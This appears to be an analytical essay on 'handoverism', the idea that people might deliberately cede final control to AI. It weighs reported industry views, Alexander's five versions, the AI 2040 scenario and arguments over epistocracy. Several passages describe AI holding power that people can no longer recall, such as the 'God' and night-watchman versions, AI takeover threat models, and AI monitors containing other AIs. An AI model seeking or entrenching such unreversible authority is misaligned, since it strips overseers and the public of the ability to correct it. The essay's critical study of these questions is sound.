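# Benevolent motives and the voluntary handover of human control to AI

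## What would it mean to hand control to AI by choice?

A handover of control to artificial intelligence is a deliberate transfer to AI of the final say over important collective decisions, such as how a state taxes and spends, when it goes to war and what its laws permit. It differs from the AI takeover described in fiction and in much safety research, where machines seize power against their makers' wishes. People might choose a handover for kind reasons, for example because they conclude that an AI would govern more wisely and fairly than any parliament. Humanity could therefore lose control of its future through the actions of sincere people trying to benefit everyone. By the autumn of 2026, people in and around the American AI industry were publicly arguing about such a handover under the name "handoverism".

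Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, observes that policymakers still lack a common understanding of "loss of control" and comparable ways to measure it. Here, control means the practical ability to settle a matter and, more importantly, to reopen it later.

### One city, four budgets

The council of a city of half a million people might at first use AI as an adviser on the budget it passes every June. The software forecasts tax receipts, projects that pension costs will exceed them within eight years, and suggests selling a half-empty car park. Officials read the advice, ignore some of it and write the budget themselves.

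A few years later the AI drafts the whole six-hundred-page document, and the councillors amend it and vote. They still have control, but probably less than the vote suggests, because the draft determines which options they see and they will pass most of its lines without reading them.

The council then changes its rules so that the AI's budget takes effect on 1 July unless a majority votes it down. The council can return to the old procedure whenever it likes. The AI now decides the budget in the ordinary sense of the word, but this is still delegation, which means letting AI decide or act while people keep the practical power to overrule it and take the task back. Much AI use already works this way. When a news report described a view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to AI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Being Against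 Handoverism* that of course AI would hold some such power, and asked what his own session with a coding agent was doing at that moment. Such a session is delegation because the programmer can discard the agent's edits.

The council hands over control with the fourth budget. Persuaded that politicians only make the numbers worse, it gives up its vote to reject the budget and its right to restore the old procedure, and the payment system now accepts instructions only from the AI. The software and the spending may be the same as last year's, but the council can no longer take back control.

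Disempowerment is the loss of people's practical ability to steer the decisions that shape their lives, whether or not the loss harms them. With the fourth budget, it happens on a known date by a recorded vote, but it can also happen without a vote. Suppose the council stops at the third arrangement and keeps its right of rejection for fifteen years but never uses it. The finance department shrinks from forty people to two, and nobody left could write a budget by July. The councillors can still formally take the task back, but the city has lost control in practice, at some point that no one noticed. The streets may be cleaner than ever throughout, but residents have still lost the ability to get a different budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of gradual loss of control across whole societies, which competition drives without any coordinated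 power-seeking.

City residents can also appeal to a national legislature or move to another town. If a country handed control to AI, its people would have fewer ways out. Humanity as a whole would have none, so any power to take back control would have to be part of the arrangement itself.

### Handoverism and successionism

The case for a handover depends heavily on two technical terms. Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic and military ones. They think such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and expect that building one with anything like current methods would end in human extinction.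 If they are right, a handover would be a catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with who agreed to it.

The case for handing control to AI assumes that someone has solved alignment and checked the result. Even then, alignment doesn't settle whose wishes the AI should follow. An AI that faithfully carries out the wishes of thirty engineers would count as aligned, even though the other eight billion people had no part in choosing those wishes.

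Most of the 2026 debate relies on a distinction that Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read by AI researchers, drew that October in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if that means trampling on human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Under handoverism, humans still put their own interests first, but conclude that having aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

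The two views differ sharply over alignment. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox, according to which successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values. A handoverist needs AI to be aligned before any handover can happen. *Making Sense of the Death Race* illustrates the successionist attitude with a falling-out between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk objected that competing machine intelligences would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

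Torres complains that the successionist label obscures a neighbouring group, people who want "posthumans" to replace our biological species but want to become those posthumans themselves, by uploading their minds or merging them with machines. The objection is fair if Alexander's pair is taken to cover every view, because someone in this group could favour aligned AI and still expect ordinary humans to lose their place.

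The distinction between handoverism and successionism is also less clear in the most extreme form of handoverism. Alexander sketches five versions of handoverism. In the one he appears to favour, titled "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). From then on, human interests come first only as long as the AI keeps putting them first. Handoverists and successionists have different motives and set different conditions, but the people living under either result would have no means of correcting it.

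"Handoverism" is ambiguous in a second way. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, in a post that Parekh reproduces, applied the word both to people who think humanity should hand over control and to people who think it inevitably will. A person building AI at one of the large laboratories told Teslo that he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other option after superintelligence. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a similarly resigned "silent consensus" across the industry (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, and he denied that they agree it is good.

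A person can choose something reluctantly, as a captain does when he throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. But someone who builds superintelligence because he thinks nobody can stop it has not decided that AI would govern better, so counting the people who expect a handover will overstate how many want one.

### Whose choice?

"By choice" doesn't specify who chooses. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?*, lists the candidates from narrowest to widest: one AI, a few laboratories, one government, two governments, billions of people. Consent depends on whether the people who choose are also the people bound by the choice.

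A person who chooses to hand their own decisions to an AI consents to the handover. A woman who lets an AI pick her pension fund, diet and holidays has consented, and she can usually change her mind. But her consent covers only her own affairs, and millions of such choices do not add up to a collective one. If every resident of a city lets an assistant decide how to vote, AI ends up steering the council although no resident agreed that it should.

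An electorate can consent to more. If the city holds a referendum on the fourth budget and it passes, the residents who voted no lose, but their refusal was counted. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a similar procedure for the whole species, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. Her subject is the pace of AI development, though the same assembly could in principle consider a handover.

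The hard part of choosing a handover is that the choice also binds people who come later. Ordinary votes bind people who never took part in them too, but those people can later vote the other way. A handover that can't be reversed removes that remedy for everyone who turns eighteen afterwards. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026), writing as a man whose daughter is about to be born, says "I do not consent," but no procedure yet exists that would give his refusal any effect.

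Finally, a small group can cede control on everyone's behalf. Its members might be officials, as when a mayor and five advisers sign a contract handing control to an AI and residents read about it afterwards. Elected officials have a mandate to govern until the next election, but that hardly allows them to hand over control in a way that makes the election pointless.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a "Plan C" in case the world fails to agree on a global pause in AI development. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together, use their lead for alignment research, and release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before their rivals could overtake them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would prefer the global pause. Releasing a superintelligence does not by itself give it the final say, but under Plan C a few companies would decide when the system was aligned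 enough, and everyone else would have to live with their decision.

Outsiders might not know there was a handover to refuse. AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. The staff's agreement also cannot stand in for the public's. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that handover is popular in the AI circles of San Francisco and Berkeley but extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo accepts that belief in handover is sincere but does not see how the process would include the consent of most of humanity.

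A workable test is that a handover is voluntary only for people who had an effective way to refuse it. When a laboratory or a cabinet gives control away, the transfer is voluntary for that group, but everyone else loses control in much the same way as if someone had taken it, even if the group meant them well.

### The benevolent-motives thesis

The benevolent-motives thesis is the claim that humans would cede control to AI mainly through sincere people acting for others' good, and that power-seekers are the lesser danger. It combines three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the other two.

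The most modest claim is that sincere idealists could bring about a handover at all. Evidence for it would include past cases of well-meaning planners taking decisions away from the people they meant to help, and people who sincerely believe in a handover and have the means to pursue it, such as a company, a ministry or access to the most capable systems. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that such people are already in place. He says that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. If that is accurate, it shows that sincere ideals can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence about handover in particular, because being willing to trade humanity for happier machines is closer to successionism. The claim would be weaker if the believers turned out to have no authority, or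 if their employers bound them to a contrary policy and kept to it.

A much stronger claim is that idealists are more likely than power-seekers or competition to bring about a handover. Sincerity alone cannot establish this, since almost everyone involved will have mixed motives. A useful test is whether the transfer would still have happened without the benevolent belief. If rivals would have forced it anyway, the cause was competition, not benevolence. The best evidence would therefore come from cases where benevolence and self-interest favor different choices, such as a company that hands over control despite having a comfortable lead and no commercial reason to do so, or an idealist who gives up money or position for the plan.

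Zhou would dismiss the whole category, because he holds that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say about other people's. That claim is too sweeping to take as a finding, but it is a reason to discount declarations of goodwill. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's careful, regretful Plan C with a technology entrepreneur's openly domineering case for racing ahead. He concludes that both make basically the same argument, that we are the good guys and so we should get there first. If he is right, nobody can infer motives from plans, and an observer who identifies idealists by their tone will count too many.

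The remaining claim is that safeguards built against bad actors would miss the idealists. This can be true even if idealists are rare, because it concerns how likely their attempts are to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that power-seekers make 40 attempts and idealists make 10, and that safeguards stop 90% of the power-seekers' attempts but only 10% of the idealists'. Four attempts by power-seekers would then succeed, compared with nine by idealists. Idealists would account for most of the successful attempts despite making fewer, because the safeguards were designed to stop power-seekers.

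Whether this claim holds depends on what triggers each safeguard. Background checks and monitors for malicious requests look for ill intent, so they would miss an honest idealist. Other safeguards ignore intent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the published policies of twelve AI companies, which use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, replicate on its own or automate AI research. An idealist who let AI take over a laboratory's research could cross the last of these thresholds as readily as a schemer. The council that gives a harmless budgeting system the final say would cross none of the four. A ceiling on capability would bind idealists and schemers alike, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting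 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This part of the thesis becomes weaker as more safeguards respond to the act of giving up recall, regardless of who does it or why.

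## Who favours a handover, and what are their reasons?

The best-known open defender of a handover, Scott Alexander, is an essayist who controls no AI system. The executives who control AI systems mostly reject the idea in public or say only that they expect it. Outsiders learn the opinions of employees and researchers from interviews, anonymous sources and overheard conversations. These people matter most to the benevolent-motives thesis because they would build the system, but they are also the hardest to count.

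### Welcome and resignation

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote that many people there saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. They were usually comparing it with extinction, which many of them thought at least 10% likely. The laboratory employee who told her he could see no other option after superintelligence added that he was far more afraid of everyone dying. He was ranking a handover above extinction, and he might well rank elected government above both if he believed it could survive superintelligence.

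Some prominent people expect a handover without clearly endorsing it. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Parekh lists him as expecting a handover, separately from those who welcome one, and lists Elon Musk as resigned to it. Musk feared in 2015 that humans would end up as an AI's pet Labrador, and by 2026 he had apparently accepted this. He has also called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system, so the remark is closer to successionism than to handoverism. The writer Ginevra Davis uses the same image in the essay "The Silicon Man" and treats our replacement as humanity's purpose.

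In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo said that some people in San Francisco would like an external force to halt the work but feel unable to stop on their own. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and considers a handoff easy to oppose in principle but hard to oppose in practice. According to roon, betting on the machines has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, and organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines whatever they set out to do. This argument would apply equally if AI governed badly, provided the organisations that used it kept growing faster than those that didn't.

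### Alexander's five versions

In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander describes five forms a handover might take. Parekh lists their titles on a scale that begins with human control today: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most refer to familiar political arrangements. If each works like its namesake, they differ a good deal in who has the final say and whether people could take it back.

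For decades, Turkey's army regarded itself as the guardian of the republic, whose founding ideology is Kemalism. It removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later let civilians return to office. An AI guardian of this kind would leave daily government to politicians and step in when they crossed a constitutional line. It would have the final say, because it would judge when they had crossed one. Voters could change the government but could not vote out the guardian. Turkish civilians eventually subdued the army, partly by prosecuting and replacing its officers, but a superintelligence would be much harder to subdue.

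"President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, puts an AI in an office that normally has limits. A legislature can refuse a president money, courts can strike down orders, and voters can choose somebody else. If those checks still worked with an AI in office, people would keep the final say and could take the job back, so this would be delegation rather than a handover. But dismissing a president only works if the army, the civil service and the tax office obey the successor, and an election may not change much once those institutions run on the same AI as the presidency.

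In a Parliament of Angels, several AIs would share authority, and a majority of them would have the final say. This offers some protection against one defective system, though less if every member came from the same company and learned from the same data. People could take power back if they chose the members and could dismiss them, but not if the parliament filled its own vacancies.

Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI night watchman would control the use of force, and people would run everything else. They would probably notice this version less than any other, but it would be among the hardest to reverse. If the public could switch the watchman off, a would-be dictator could too, so its designers would have a respectable reason to remove the switch. That may explain why this version is next to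 God on the scale, even though it is the least intrusive.

Under "God", the version Alexander appears to favour, the AI has the final say over everything, and people could regain it only if the AI chose to give it back. They therefore have to finish checking the AI's alignment before the transfer. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. This objection is stronger against "God" than against the other four versions, because people who found a mistake even a day after the transfer would be too late to correct it.

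### AI 2040

According to Teslo, the most concrete account of a handover comes from a policy proposal. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues present a scenario called "Plan A" on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which had earlier predicted that the race to build superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They offer Plan A mainly as a recommendation and do not expect the world to adopt it.

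In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040, with people governing AI in the meantime. All AI research has to be published, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments enforce limits because they can see what everyone is doing. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement analogous to nuclear deterrence.

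The authors describe AI's part in governing people most vividly in the future they want to prevent. If the companies raced and somehow succeeded in aligning their systems, a tiny group, perhaps one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present this group with options for what to do next, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Formally the AIs would only advise, but the humans would be choosing among options they could not have written and probably could not check. Under Plan A, many companies and governments would get this kind of advice, with about a decade to prepare, instead of one small group with a few months.

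In *AI 2040*, Larsen and colleagues also suspect that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on, perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil and expects to use the power responsibly. If so, a sincere wish to do good is already helping to drive the AI race, although the executives plan to keep power themselves rather than hand it to AI.

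### Older versions of the idea

The fictional AI-run society that AI founders cite most readily is the Culture, from a series of novels that Iain M. Banks began publishing in 1987. Superintelligent "Minds" run this civilisation, which has no scarcity, and humans live well under their care. Parekh reports that Musk calls these books the best picture of an AI future, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good one. Unlike people on a planet governed by a single AI, citizens of the Culture can leave it whenever they like.

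In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this proposal, a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. This was an attempt at fairness, since everyone's wishes would count and the AI's builders could not impose their own values. But the AI would act on a prediction of what improved versions of people would want, and living people who objected might be told that their improved selves would disagree. Yudkowsky has since argued for halting work on superintelligence.

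Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", suggested an "AI nanny" in 2012. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use worldwide surveillance powers to prevent anyone from building dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. It would have a strong inhibition against doing what most of humanity opposed. After 200 years, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI instead of returning it to people.

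### What do people at Anthropic believe?

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They said a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems and not fight to keep it. "Some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand. The reported view also merges a forecast with a recommendation, an ambiguity it shares with the word "handoverism".

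Mills attributes a moral argument to "Amodei and others". On this view, once AI has clearly outperformed people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control; supporters point to self-driving cars. She then lists remarks that Amodei had made over two years:

- In February 2026 he said in a New York Times interview that people would want to give AI the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
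- That month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around".
- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he suggested, as one possible future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values.

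Mills also reports that Amodei foresaw "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Only the economic remark describes something close to a handover. A hospital that lets AI choose drug doses has delegated a task, even if many lives depend on it, as long as the doctors can take the task back. The research remark is a forecast about who will direct laboratories, and the weapons remark depends on what an enemy does first. An AI that decides what each person deserves to receive would hold a central power of government, and people who depended on it for their income would find it hard to overrule it. But Amodei raised this only as a possibility, in an essay two years before the row.

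Amodei replied the same day, denying that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion absurd. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him as saying that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

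Williams doesn't believe the denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also considers handoverism mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with the resources available and has considerable influence in AI companies, especially Anthropic. His argument is stronger about Anthropic than about Amodei himself, because Brown's talk of a "handoff" is evidence of what one co-founder expected, and Amodei may disagree with Brown.

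Other evidence makes the denial look incomplete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. An old company slide, revealed in litigation, also summed up the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He used one of Anthropic's own models to help compare Amodei's reply with Amodei's other public statements, and found that they matched, though the slide came closest to a contradiction.

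Williams and Mowshowitz are answering different questions. Mowshowitz checked whether Amodei had changed his public position and found that he hadn't. Williams asks where Amodei's plans would lead. A person can sincerely want parliaments to govern AI and still build systems that leave parliaments with little to decide. Amodei accepts that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this fully autonomously. But he has not said where the limit should lie. The Straits Times reported that, according to Anthropic's filing to go public, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. This is still delegation rather than a handover if Anthropic's engineers could do without Claude. It is easier to investigate whether they could than to find out what Amodei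 privately hopes.

Lovely thinks the larger point is that all the leading companies are racing to build a machine that makes people obsolete, and that "No one voted for this". He thinks the dispute over who wants to surrender to AI leaves this out. On this view, Amodei's praise of democratic process comes too late, because nobody asked the public whether to start building it.

### The people who say no

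A week before the Axios report, Dean Ball published *The Silent Consensus*, an essay version of his Harvard lecture, on OpenAI's website. Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. In the lecture, he described an industry that expects AI to run companies and governments because it will be better at running them. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, and he rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy".

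Ball's main argument is that AI's effects have come more slowly than believers expected. If someone had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, he said, the believer would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. This is a fair point against people who think the end is near, but it doesn't answer the concern that humans could lose control gradually. Ball also conceded that he might be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said in remarks that The Harvard Crimson reported, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to "go out the window". He detests the sense of inevitability, yet he would give up his own position if AI's competitive advantage were large enough.

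Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, disavowed the silent consensus that Axios reported at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. Leike works on alignment, which someone would have to solve before a handover. His dissent doesn't refute a report about "some employees", but it makes it harder to treat handoverism as Anthropic's settled view.

The heads of rival companies have been blunter. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". He may have meant both that the bargain is wrong and that people wouldn't accept it.

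He and Wang have commercial reasons to speak. Anthropic had gone public a week before the Axios report, and both men compete with it for customers, staff and investors. Mills adds that some AI leaders are privately frustrated with talk of turning over decisions because they fear it feeds a public backlash. An executive with that worry would praise human control whatever he believed. Amodei similarly accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said that their products automated work in much the same way as his. As head of a newly public company, he also had a reason to reassure the public. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what these men would do. It would be better evidence if one of them withheld a product or accepted a limit even though it hurt his company.

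Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has gone further than most in explaining how people could stay in charge. In Mowshowitz's summary, aligned AIs would monitor other AIs and stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them, while people supervised the system. This plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz considers this typical. Although most leaders know that people do not want a handover, he argues, they have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. He knows of only one better alternative to a handover, which is to not build superintelligence.

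### How common is the view?

In the most often repeated estimate, Teslo says that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. According to Parekh, Teslo formed her picture of opinion by talking to people in and around the laboratories during her first weeks in the city, so the figure is best read as one careful newcomer's impression.

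Even a random poll of 50 people would leave more doubt than her range suggests. If 35% of them favoured handover, the usual margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 48%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 350 people. Her conversations were also not a random sample, because a writer asking about handover will tend to meet people who have thought about it and are willing to discuss it, and sceptics may have little to say.

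The definition of the view matters more than the arithmetic behind the estimate. Parekh applies the estimate to people who hold "some version" of the view, after describing a range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to accepting one to avoid something worse. Williams cites the same estimate as the share that "supports" handover. If 35 in every 100 people hold some version of the view and 25 of them are resigned to a handover, only ten want one. Ball, who calls the view "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, adds that people don't always think it is good.

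Teslo's estimate is good enough to show that handoverism is more than an eccentric's opinion, particularly since Ball and the Axios sources, who have different interests, describe something similar. It can't support comparisons between companies or claims about how many people would act on the belief if they had the chance.

### Which reasons are benevolent?

Preventing deaths is the most clearly benevolent reason for a handover. People who give it are thinking of patients and accident victims they will never meet, and they could be right that AI would save lives in each case. But the argument supports much less than a handover. If an AI diagnoses cancer better than any doctor, hospitals have a strong reason to use it for diagnosis, but that doesn't justify letting it set taxes or giving up the power to replace it when something better comes along.

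Fairness is also a benevolent motive when it is meant to benefit everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal and Amodei's speculative economy are examples. Alexander's comparison of the state to a service provider is somewhat similar, since a good provider serves all its customers. Much of the appeal of this reason comes from a fear of human rulers. Someone who has read *AI 2040* and imagines one executive commanding an army of superintelligences may reasonably prefer an AI that doesn't answer to any particular person.

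The wish to avoid extinction is harder to classify as benevolent, because the person who holds it would also die. It can still be sincere concern for everyone else, and the people in Teslo's conversations seem to accept a handover more because of this wish than because of any vision of utopia. How strongly it supports a handover depends on the alternatives. If governments could enforce a pause, someone who favoured a handover only to prevent extinction would no longer have a reason to. The employee who told Teslo that superintelligence "cannot" be stopped had already ruled out such a pause.

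The belief that a handover is inevitable is a prediction, neither benevolent nor selfish in itself. A kind person who holds it might try to make sure the AI in charge is gentle, while an ambitious person might try to own that AI. Both would speed up the transfer, and roon's advice about success could persuade either of them. The belief also makes a handover more likely, because an engineer who thinks nobody can stop it won't spend much time trying, and the laboratories employ many of the people best placed to try.

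## Does knowing better give a right to rule?

People who would welcome a handover mostly believe that an AI would govern better than elected humans do. They could be right about that and still have no case, because it takes a further argument to get from knowing better to having a right to rule. Philosophers have disputed that argument since Plato, with human beings as the candidates. Epistocracy is their name for rule by those who know more, or for a system that gives such people more political power. The argument for it has three steps:

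1. Some people know better than others how to govern.
2. Everyone has a right to competent government.
3. Therefore the people who know better should rule.

A defender of handover only has to put an AI in the first line.

### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people of a democracy, the sailors for its politicians, and the stargazer for the philosophers, who Plato thought should rule.

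Evidence about modern voters gives him some support. Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University and probably the best-known living defender of epistocracy, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that sixty years of surveys show that the typical American voter is ignorant or misinformed about basic facts, such as whether unemployment is rising or falling. He blames incentives rather than stupidity. A single vote almost never changes an election, so a voter deciding whether to study economics is like a student whose reward for passing the exam is a one-in-100-million chance of winning $10 million, which is worth ten cents on average.

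Brennan's chief opponent, David Estlund of Brown University, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he adds only that parents also do badly on questionnaires about raising children, but may still make good decisions.

Plato's comparison leaves out disagreement about where the ship should go, which is a good deal of what politics is about. A navigator can tell the owner which course reaches Corinth soonest, but whether to go to Corinth isn't a question about navigation.

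John Stuart Mill thought everyone should have a say in government, but that more knowledgeable people should have a greater one. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed giving two or more votes to people in skilled occupations, members of the professions and graduates. He rejected wealth as a qualification, except as a makeshift, and wanted voluntary examinations through which even the poorest person could earn the extra votes. He thought equal voting was wrong in principle because it taught citizens that ignorance deserved as much power as knowledge, so he didn't see his scheme as a temporary measure. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues against the many interpreters who read it as one.

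Mill also set a limit that a handover would break. He thought the educated must never have enough extra votes to outweigh everyone else, because even clever people stop listening to reasons when they hold all the power. He wanted them "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". An AI with a few thousand votes in a national election might satisfy that condition, but an AI with the final say could not. Mill argued elsewhere against even a good despot, so his work gives little support to anyone who wants one.

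### Brennan's juries

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends the right to competent government by describing three juries. The first convicts the defendant without paying attention to the trial, the second convicts on the basis of conspiracy theories, and the third convicts him for being a Muslim. Any of them might convict a guilty man by luck, but Brennan thinks that no government should enforce such a verdict and that the defendant has no duty to submit to it. He draws from this a "competence principle" that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made incompetently by any body.

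Under this principle, a badly made decision can wrong people even if it turns out to be right. A doctor who chooses a drug by reading the letters in alphabet soup wrongs the patient even if the drug works. Brennan applies the same standard to elections because voters impose a government on children, resident foreigners and the outvoted minority, none of whom can opt out. If most voters choose at random or out of racism, he argues, they wrong those people as the bad juries wrong the defendant.

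The comparison is more persuasive about what people deserve than about what to do. A court can question a dozen jurors in an afternoon, with lawyers for both sides in the room. Questioning a whole electorate would require an official exam, and Brennan concedes that a ruling party might use one to disenfranchise its opponents. He recommends a trial run in one American state with a fairly honest government, such as New Hampshire, before anyone goes further.

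Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, objects that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. A juror who has taken a bribe may understand the evidence perfectly but can't be trusted to judge it fairly. Brennan can partly answer this, because his principle also disqualifies morally unreasonable people, but an economics exam would not identify them. The equivalent question about an AI is whether it is aligned, which an excellent record at forecasting tax receipts doesn't establish.

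### "What makes you boss?"

Even if people have a right to competent government, it doesn't follow that the most competent person has a right to govern. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient about the patient's illness, but is allowed to operate mainly because the patient agreed. Most citizens never agreed to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one.

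Brennan agrees with him about this. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an excerpt from a draft of his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, he says that his dietitian sister-in-law knows better than he does what he should eat but may not force him to eat it. His argument rests instead on what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that people who are ignorant or unreasonable about politics should have no power over others, or less of it. This is a reason to take power from some people, but he leaves open what, if anything, justifies giving it to anyone.

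This reply clears Brennan of the fallacy but doesn't fully justify epistocracy. If half the voters lose the vote by failing an exam, each remaining voter's share of power doubles, and they use it over people who no longer have any. Somebody has to justify that gain to the people who lost the vote.

Estlund would require the justification to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A man who thinks his race should rule doesn't hold a qualified view, so his objection can't defeat a constitution. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund's example is religion. Suppose one faith is true, so its members know better than everyone else how people should live. If knowledge gave them authority, they would be entitled to rule people who had sincere and reasonable doubts about that faith. Most people think they would not be, whichever faith turned out to be true.

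Reasonable people will disagree in the same way about who is competent to vote. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever sister. She may vote well although she would fail any test. Another of his examples is a voter who knows no economics but thinks one candidate is so dangerous to civil liberties that economics hardly matters in this election.

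Brennan's main answer is that democracies already draw a line like this when they set a voting age. Some seventeen-year-olds would vote more sensibly than David Duke, the former Ku Klux Klan leader, but only Duke is allowed to vote. Brennan considers this a small injustice. He thinks a well-run examination would be about as unjust, and that letting incompetent people rule is worse. He also points out that anyone who failed could study and try again. The comparison has some force against people who accept a voting age without question. It is weaker for a fifty-year-old who has failed four times, because a voting age excludes people only until they reach it, and some people might never pass the examination.

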